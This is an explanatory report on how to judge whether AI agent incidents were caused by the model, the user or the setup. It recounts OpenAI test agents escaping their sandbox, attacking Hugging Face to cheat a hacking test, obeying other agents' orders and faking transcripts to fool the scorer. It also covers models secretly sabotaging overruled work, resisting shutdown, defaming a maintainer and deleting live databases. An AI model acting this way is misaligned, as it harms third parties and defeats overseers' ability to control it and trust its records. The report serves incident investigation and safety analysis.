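Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had intended them to work without internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed these actions, so the natural assumption after a break-in, that a criminal had used a powerful tool, was wrong.

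OpenAI also took a while to find this out. Its agents had been using an internal service for installing software as an improvised message board. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, which responders traced to the agents, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI investigated more widely only after another alert on July 19, and it made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

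By then OpenAI had destroyed some of the evidence without meaning to. After the July 5 incident its engineers rebuilt the software service, and this also wiped the message board. The agents built a new board within hours of the tests resuming.

### Which model, whose instructions, what permissions

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account. It estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let all three investigators onto its premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

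Even identifying the model accurately took several attempts. OpenAI's announcement of July 21 named GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later OpenAI clarified that the second was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Wijk and colleagues then found that the prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. A customer can't conclude from this split that GPT-5.6 Sol is much the safer of the two without also knowing whether OpenAI ran them about equally often on similar tasks.

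In its prompts, OpenAI told each agent to break into its target through one specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. Nothing in the prompts called for an attack on another company. On the message board, however, agents received requests and assignments from other agents, and Wijk and colleagues think they may have taken these for instructions. OpenAI describes one agent that held back because its task did not include Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. Someone who kept only the original prompt would have no record of the instruction this agent acted on.

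OpenAI let the agents install software packages but had not given them access to the internet or, in these runs, to one another. The agents gained both kinds of access by exploiting flaws in the service that supplied the packages. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products because the tests were meant to measure hacking ability. It was also not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, on these tests.

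OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So the configuration and the tasks both contributed heavily. As with Mackie's house fire, this doesn't exclude the model as a cause, and only a comparison with other models under the same conditions could show how much the model contributed.

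### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues originally had two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what prompts they had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test contributed.

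OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from June 26 to July 13. By its account, a model first gained administrator access to the software service on June 26, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of improvised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until July 19. It also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's response, so the investigators could not examine why the earlier warnings had no effect.

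The extra visits changed the findings considerably, and the investigators expanded and revised their report after each one. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, which it had found by searching for agents that used the main message board. Both searches selected agents by what they had done, so the transcripts alone cannot show how often an agent in the same test never used the board.

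The records can show what happened once an agent was on the board. Of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. A few refused, and one reasoned that the hacking was "clearly unethical". A share that high is hard to attribute to chance, although the agents were recruiting one another, so their decisions were not independent.

Access to the reasoning also changed the explanation of why the agents did it. In July OpenAI said the agents had wanted to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so they could trick it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. In August OpenAI described the same mistaken belief but still called looking up solutions online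 a primary driver. Logs of the agents' actions would have fit either motive.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the engagement. It limited verbatim quotations from the chains of thought to thirty and removed some context about how it had trained the prototype. The investigators write that they noted where it withheld any other information important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the wording is probably kinder to OpenAI than it would have been from an investigator who did not need a company's invitation.

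### When agents can alter the evidence

The agents thought the automated scorer would search their transcripts for cheating, which gave them a reason to falsify the transcripts that the investigators would later read. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with them. Some developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found a falsified result in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

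Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. The steps an agent took to set up the trick also remained visible in its transcript. The 96 transcripts were therefore still mostly usable. But the automated search that found them missed some known instances, and subtler falsification would have been harder to detect.

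Gaps in the transcripts were more common than fakes. Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' virtual machines sometimes reset and lost recent history. To estimate the loss, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Comparing two separately stored records this way is a good check on either, provided the agents can't edit both.

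OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it, so they could have altered or deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators thought this unlikely, since the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little to gain, but they could not rule it out. METR has since argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure. For the retailer, this would mean storing the agent's logs on a machine that the agent's key does not open.

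The agents did not seem interested in altering their chains of thought, and one reasoned that its thoughts might not be logged. The chains of thought were therefore probably more reliable than the record of commands in this incident, although actions are usually assumed to be harder to fake than words.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they described. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no deliberate lies in the analyses, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed any. Hugging Face had avoided this conflict of interest by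 accident. The commercial models it tried first refused to process records of an attack, so it used GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from another developer.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR had published a more ambitious plan the day before the two sides agreed on the investigation's scope. As summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a full inquiry would first establish the extent and character of the misconduct. This would include which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The inquiry would then look for the cause of the behavior: whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether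 the developer's planned remedies would address that cause.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

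The investigation at OpenAI was one of these narrower ones. It did not cover the questions that bear most directly on the model's disposition: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse under different conditions, and how training had produced the behavior. The investigators also could not run the prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into two companies, but it also prevents anyone from putting the model back in the same situation to see what it does.

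OpenAI examined the training and found that complicated forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing network settings, had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype. It also found that training had reinforced them. Unauthorized communication between agents had increased too. This is the best available evidence that the prototype already tended to misbehave before the test. It comes from the developer, and the investigators' remit did not include checking it. But a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own training, and OpenAI could have blamed the incident entirely on missing safeguards and broken tasks.

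A later agreement between METR and Anthropic comes closer to the full plan. It concerns incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the company's own search had missed, which contained a further incident. METR's list of updates showed no report on the investigation as of November 23, 2026, but the list also omits the Hugging Face report, so this is only weak evidence that none had been published.

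Giving evaluators wider access does not guarantee that the public will see more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". The following month, METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

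That assessment was about the pace of research, but the same conflict would arise in a root-cause investigation of an incident, where the most useful evidence may be details of how a company trains its models. Under similar terms, a customer might learn that METR considered a model responsible for a failure without seeing the evidence for that judgment.

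## Judging the claim that the user caused it

Once investigators have the records, they can test the possible causes one at a time. They often suspect the user first, because most of what an agent does starts with something a person typed. They can test that suspicion with the four questions below. The questions are easiest to ask in order, because investigators can often answer the first from the records alone but need an experiment to answer the last.

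### Four questions about the request

*Did the user ask for the harmful act, forbid it, or leave it open?* *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it pursues its own aim against the user's instructions. The retailer's case falls between the two, because the engineer asked for disk space and didn't mention databases.

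*Was the use foreseeable?* People who use AI models get tired, leave things out and sometimes mean harm. Users will keep making the common mistakes whichever model a buyer picks, so the buyer should compare how models perform when users make them. A bizarre request that is unlikely to recur matters much less, even if the model handled it badly.

One way to judge whether the user's wording caused the failure is to test whether ordinary rewordings of the request still produce it. If the agent deletes the database only when the engineer writes "clear everything", the wording explains a lot. It explains little if the agent also deletes the database after "free some space" and "the disk is full, please sort it out". The rewordings should be ones that people would write without knowing about the failure, because anyone with hindsight can write a request that prevents one particular accident.

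A failure is model-caused if another model would not have done the same thing for the same request. This can be true even when the user explicitly asked for harm.

Simulations by Lynch and colleagues show why a harmful request isn't enough to establish that the user caused the failure. In one, a fictional founder who is closing his company asks GPT-5.5 to tell the investors that $180,000 remains for them. The files on his laptop show a $35,000 payment to himself and a lawyer's instruction not to send any figure until she has approved it. GPT-5.5 sent the notices to 11 investors and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run of the scenario, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors after the founder had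 told it to stop. The founder is to blame for the fraud, but his request cannot explain why the same model helped him in one run and refused in another.

A second simulation rules out a request as the explanation, because nobody asked for sabotage. In it, an AI company's research agent has objected to an experiment, and its managers have overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. Chance is not a good explanation either, since the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate is about 34% to 74%, while the upper limit for a model with no cases in 20 runs is about 16%.

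The comparison has limits as a ranking of models because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and other models might fail in a version tailored to them. Twelve of Gemini's 20 runs also included a remark that it might be in a test. Still, the models differed enough in this scenario that an investigator could not reasonably blame the instructions alone.

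### When the wording explained most of the behavior

In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, reported that several models had sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a task. Each model requested and solved arithmetic problems one at a time. After a few problems, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the script, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled it less often. Many readers took this as evidence that models want to survive.

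Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar test and varied the instructions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

| What Gemini's instructions said | Runs in which it accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
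| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Anything except an immediate request for the next problem counted as a failure, including an attempt to submit early or save work, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The wording still had a very large effect. By the rule of three, no failures in 1,000 runs puts the true failure rate below about 0.3%, compared with 16% under the weaker instruction. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs when the instructions gave the shutdown precedence.

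Gemini's chain of thought fits the explanation that its instructions were ambiguous. When it did not comply, its reasoning focused on how to finish the problems or save its progress, and often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the ambiguity explained the behavior better than a survival drive. They did not rule out such a drive, but thought this test was too sensitive to wording to detect a mild one.

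Palisade replied that it had never claimed a survival drive and agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete the task. But it disputed that better wording solved the problem. In its own tests, some models still resisted when given clearer instructions. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions made resistance more common, and making the problems harder had almost no effect. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own test and found it worked less well than theirs.

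A small independent replication supports part of each position. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, a participant ran o4-mini in Palisade's environment. The model sabotaged the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and never with wording modeled on DeepMind's. The participant changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so the result can't show which change mattered.

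Wording was clearly a major cause, since the behavior vanished in the same model when little else changed. But the instruction that failed was fairly clear. In the replication, it told o4-mini to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and most people who wrote that would think they had settled which instruction came first. Although the user had forbidden the model to resist shutdown, it still did so in about one run in seven. The choice of model mattered too, since o3 resisted more often than Gemini in Palisade's tests.

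What a prompt's effect shows also depends on how many prompts were tried before finding it. Someone who tries enough prompts can probably find one that produces almost any behavior, and another that stops it. Palisade says it found the shutdown behavior on roughly its second attempt, which suggests that ordinary instructions can trigger it. DeepMind's team revised its instructions after reading how the model had failed, which a user who has not yet seen the failure can't do.

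### The misuse defense

Companies that face lawsuits often argue that the user misused the product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. They claimed that ChatGPT had advised him on methods and offered to help with a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In a November filing, OpenAI argued that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm, according to PC Gamer. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* quotes a stronger statement from the same filing, that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

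Evidence that a user misused the model could prove that misuse contributed to the failure without proving that misuse alone caused it. Misuse and the model's replies can be joint causes, just as a short circuit and nearby flammable material together cause the fire in Mackie's house fire example.

It is hard to tell from a few messages what the user asked for, because the conversations went on for months. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts can be accurate, but they aren't enough to establish whether the user caused the failure, because a message that offers a crisis line may also mention suicide, and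 a hundred good replies don't make a dangerous one harmless. An investigator would have to read what the model wrote at the points where a different answer could have mattered.

The foreseeability part of the defense is weak. OpenAI's usage policies already prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and its monitoring was flagging the subject, so the company could foresee that use. Lawyers commonly plead every available defense, so the word "unforeseeable" may not reflect what OpenAI believed. The family's complaint, by contrast, calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

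OpenAI also argued that Adam had circumvented ChatGPT's safeguards, which its terms forbid. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was trying to shift blame onto the teenager, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*. How much the user's conduct explains depends on how much effort the circumvention took. It explains more if the circumvention required technical tricks that few people would find, but if a distressed teenager could do it in ordinary conversation, other teenagers will too, and the weakness is in the product. A breach of the terms proves that the use was unauthorized, but it does not show that another model would have given the same answers. Giving the same conversations to other models would test that, though a court may decide liability without doing so.

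*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* still listed the suit as current in March 2026. OpenAI has since made a related argument about the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss a suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned. That may be a good answer to the claim that OpenAI should have warned someone about this man, but it is less relevant to how a model should respond to people who seem to be planning violence, because a developer can foresee that some users will plan violence.

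*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen further complaints filed in one week of October 2026, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The number of complaints is weak evidence about causation, particularly because the eight states have the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages.

The users' responsibility is much clearer in the dispute over Grok's sexualized images. Around the start of January 2026, people on the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the images sexualized children. X, which xAI owns, warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

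These users asked for the harmful act, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible. But their requests were easy to foresee, since the United States had passed a law against publishing such AI-made images the previous May. Many of the requests also needed no trick to get past a safeguard. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. The company could therefore prevent much of the harm without punishing users or changing their behavior, which shows that "the users did it" was an incomplete account of the cause. The block does not establish that Grok's underlying model was worse than its rivals, because a filter around the model can have the same effect.

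### What MJ Rathbun's owner wrote and what the agent added

The MJ Rathbun case is harder to judge because the owner gave the agent a combative character but, by the owner's account, never asked for an attack. In February 2026 an AI agent using that name offered a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted such contributions to come from people. As Willison (2026) reported at the time, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's supposed prejudice. The agent had researched him, and its post of about 1,100 words accused him of gatekeeping.

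The owner came forward anonymously later that month. Shambaugh published the owner's account with his own analysis, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The owner was both user and operator, so the instructions included a standing description of the agent's character in a file called SOUL.md.

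That file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to "call things out" and not to "stand down" when it was right. It also contained one general prohibition, "Don't be an asshole". So the owner gave the agent a lot of latitude, but neither requested the attack nor clearly forbade it. The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the owner did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The agent may have written that line itself, in which case part of the provocation came from the agent rather than the owner.

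Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand. His evidence includes an activity record, described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which shows the agent working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the owner could have sent an instruction at any time during those hours. The owner's confession cannot be verified, and one sentence in it, read literally, admits telling the agent "what to say or how to respond", presumably because the owner left out the word "not". The full message history would settle whether the owner directed the attack, but only the owner has it.

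If the account is true, the owner still contributed by writing a provocative description, letting the agent publish without review and leaving it running for six days afterwards. A reasonable person could foresee that an agent with these instructions would be rude to somebody, but it was less obvious that it would research a stranger and try to damage his reputation. Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards, which suggests that fairly ordinary instructions were enough. But nobody has shown that a milder description would have prevented the attack.

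Nobody can say whether another model would have behaved better. The owner switched between models from several companies, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the one involved as an "Unknown large language model". Lynch and colleagues cite the incident as a real-world warning sign of agentic misalignment. That reading is reasonable if the owner told the truth, but the failure can't count against any particular company's product because the owner's switching left the model unidentified.

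### Why blame leans towards people

Even careful observers may blame people too readily when people and machines share control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what it did. One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where a misleading indicator light contributed to the operators' mistakes. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which happened after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle an unfamiliar situation. Case studies like these show how the pattern can arise, but not how common it is.

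In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. Participants read about cars with a primary driver, who steered, and a secondary driver, who could take over. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the primary driver was steering safely until the secondary driver intervened and killed a pedestrian, so only the secondary driver had made a mistake. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both had made mistakes. When only one driver was at fault, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine were both at fault, they blamed the machine less.

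Accidents with AI agents often resemble the case with two mistakes. The user writes a vague request or approves something without reading it, and the agent does something careless. If people judge agents as they judge cars, the attribution rate *a* will be lowest when the user also made a mistake. The experiments can't show how much lower, because participants knew from the story who had made which mistake, whereas after a real incident people may first have to discover that the agent made one.

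In other experiments, people were harsher on machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado asked people to judge mistakes by automated cars and by human drivers. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account but still blamed the automated cars more. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how people divide blame between a human and a machine in the same accident, while the second concerns how severely they judge a machine driver compared with a human driver. A fully autonomous agent may therefore attract more blame than a human in its place, while an agent that a person nominally supervises attracts less.

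Recent evidence about AI agents is also mixed. The mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues disagreed about whether to blame the AI system at all. After the matplotlib incident, roughly a quarter of commenters sided with the agent and criticized Shambaugh for rejecting its code, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The commenters were self-selected and don't represent the public, but their reaction shows that people can blame even the target of an agent's attack.

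### Alexey Grigorev's deleted database

Users can also blame themselves. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses for engineers, did so in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website. The agent controlled his cloud servers through Terraform, a program that creates and destroys servers and relies on a "state file" that lists the ones it manages. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from his existing course platform. He combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

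Grigorev had left the state file, Terraform's list of existing resources, on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied over an archive that contained the old state file. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. When the agent proposed deleting everything on the list with one command, he let it. The command destroyed the platform, two and a half years of students' work and the backups he had been counting on. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored it a day later.

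Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault," explaining that he had relied too much on the agent and on untested backups. Several accounts agree. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Tom's Hardware attributed it to "improper supervision". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) blamed overreliance and insufficient safeguards.

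All of these were real causes. He had even switched off the prompts that would have asked his permission before each command. Unlike the people in Elish's cases, he had plenty of control and chose to give it up. But in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he gave details that make the agent look worse. He recalled telling it explicitly not to touch the live system, to delete only the new resources and to show him the list first. He then approved a command without knowing that it would do what he had forbidden. The agent had access to both his instructions and the replaced file when it proposed the command.

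Grigorev told Rootly that he did not think Claude was to blame. He added that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the command, because he knew exactly what would happen. He said this as part of an argument for taking responsibility, but it is also evidence that the agent made a difference, since by his account the database would have survived if he had done the job himself. A buyer would want to know how another agent would have acted with the same instructions, archive and freedom from permission checks. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the model caused the failure.

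Grigorev's remedies addressed the causes he had identified. He added independent backups, protected the database against deletion and stored the state file online. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, wrote that none of Grigorev's precautions changed the agent, which is not quite right, because he restricted what it could do. He kept the agent, which he said saved him too much time to give up. These precautions are sensible whichever model he uses, but they also mean that he remained a Claude Code customer after it deleted his database, and never had to find out whether a competing agent would have left it alone.

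## Judging the claim that the configuration or the surrounding software caused it

Grigorev had switched off the permission prompts, so part of his loss came from how he had set up the agent, not from what he asked it to do. Companies whose agents do damage often give similar explanations, saying that the key was too broad, that nobody had to approve the change, or that the software around the model gave it the wrong text. These explanations are usually true, because an agent can't delete a database it can't reach, but they are also usually incomplete. The retailer's agent could have used its key to list, copy or move files, or it could have left them alone, so the key explains why deletion was possible but not why the agent chose it. Similarly, the misconfiguration that connected Anthropic's test agents to the internet does not explain what they did there.

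### The same permissions in other hands

An investigator can ask whether a careful person with the same permissions would have done the same thing, and whether another model would have. Suppose a careful engineer would have noticed that the retailer's database was live, but every model on the market would have deleted it. The retailer then has a good reason to keep agents off that server, but no reason to prefer one model to another. If the engineer would have deleted it too, because someone had labeled the live machine "test", the set-up explains the deletion better than the use of an agent or the choice of model does.

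Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compared models in this way on 96 reported incidents. They rebuilt each incident offline with the hazard that public reports had blamed, such as a test suite that shares a database with the live site. For nearly every incident, they also built an otherwise identical version without the hazard. Five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. The hazards were necessary for almost all the harm, but most runs with a hazard caused no harm.

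How much the choice of model mattered depended on the kind of mistake. The table gives the share of runs that ended in harm when the hazard was present:

| Kind of mistake | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount | 21% | 21% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Taking a high-impact step without a confirmation or limit | 43% | 44% | 29% | 43% | 32% |
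| Breaking an explicit rule from the user | 30% | 23% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Following instructions planted in outside text | 28% | 22% | 0% | 9% | 7% |

The models hardly differ in the first row, so a buyer choosing among these five could reasonably treat such mistakes as background failures and work on permissions instead. In the third row, the choice of model mattered a great deal. The first row rests on only ten rebuilt incidents and the third on only eight, mostly with three runs per model. Equal averages can also hide differences, because two models may each fail a fifth of the time but on different incidents.

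On the 63 rebuilds where all six models could be compared, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of its runs, while the five older models ranged from 15% to 35%. It avoided harm in five rebuilds where at least four of the older models had caused it. Those failures would now count as model-caused, since a safer model is available.

These results apply to the rebuilt situations and only indirectly to the original incidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues could not see the companies' logs, and they filled gaps such as a missing system prompt with neutral defaults.

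### Amazon and the Kiro interruption

In mid-December 2025, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Two months later, the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

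Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error". Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. In a public statement, it attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action.

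The two accounts are compatible, since the engineer's role may have been too broad and Kiro may also have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon's argument that the same thing could happen with any tool shows only that the permissions allowed the deletion. To show that Kiro made no difference, Amazon would need evidence that engineers or other tools with the same role would have deleted the environment about as often. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is the relevant comparison, but it gave no figures.

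The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A second reviewer would catch a person's bad change as well as an agent's, so this remedy fits Amazon's explanation of user error at least as well as it fits an error by the agent, although The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile with user error.

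The public record lacks the facts needed to determine how much Kiro contributed. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. If the engineer read a plan to delete the environment and approved it, "user error" describes much of what happened. It describes less if the engineer had turned off the prompts or approved a step whose effect was unclear. Neither account includes the engineer's request or names the model behind Kiro. They also don't say whether Kiro had any sign that customers depended on the environment, which matters a lot because deleting and recreating a broken test environment is ordinary practice.

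Both sides have a stake in the explanation. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, had set a goal of 80% weekly use among its staff. The newspaper's sources were anonymous employees, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". They also described a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon told GeekWire that the second incident happened elsewhere in the company, not in AWS. That corrects the location but doesn't explain the cause.

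### The reference that disappeared from Amazon's document

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. These were separate from the Kiro interruption. A briefing note for a meeting about them described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to Gen-AI before the meeting and that the *Financial Times* had seen both versions.

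Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, with a cause "unrelated to AI". In the same reply, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool's bad advice was therefore one of the causes, along with the old wiki, the engineer's trust in the advice and the systems that let one error spread so far. Amazon may mean that an engineer reading the wiki directly would have made the same mistake, in which case the tool made no difference. To support that claim, Amazon would have to show that other engineers, or other models, would not have noticed that the page was out of date.

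Amazon's reply does not mention the deleted reference. The deletion is weak evidence of concealment, because an editor may have removed a claim that the facts did not support. But the reply does not answer the draft's claim of a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, because it discusses only incidents from a single week.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

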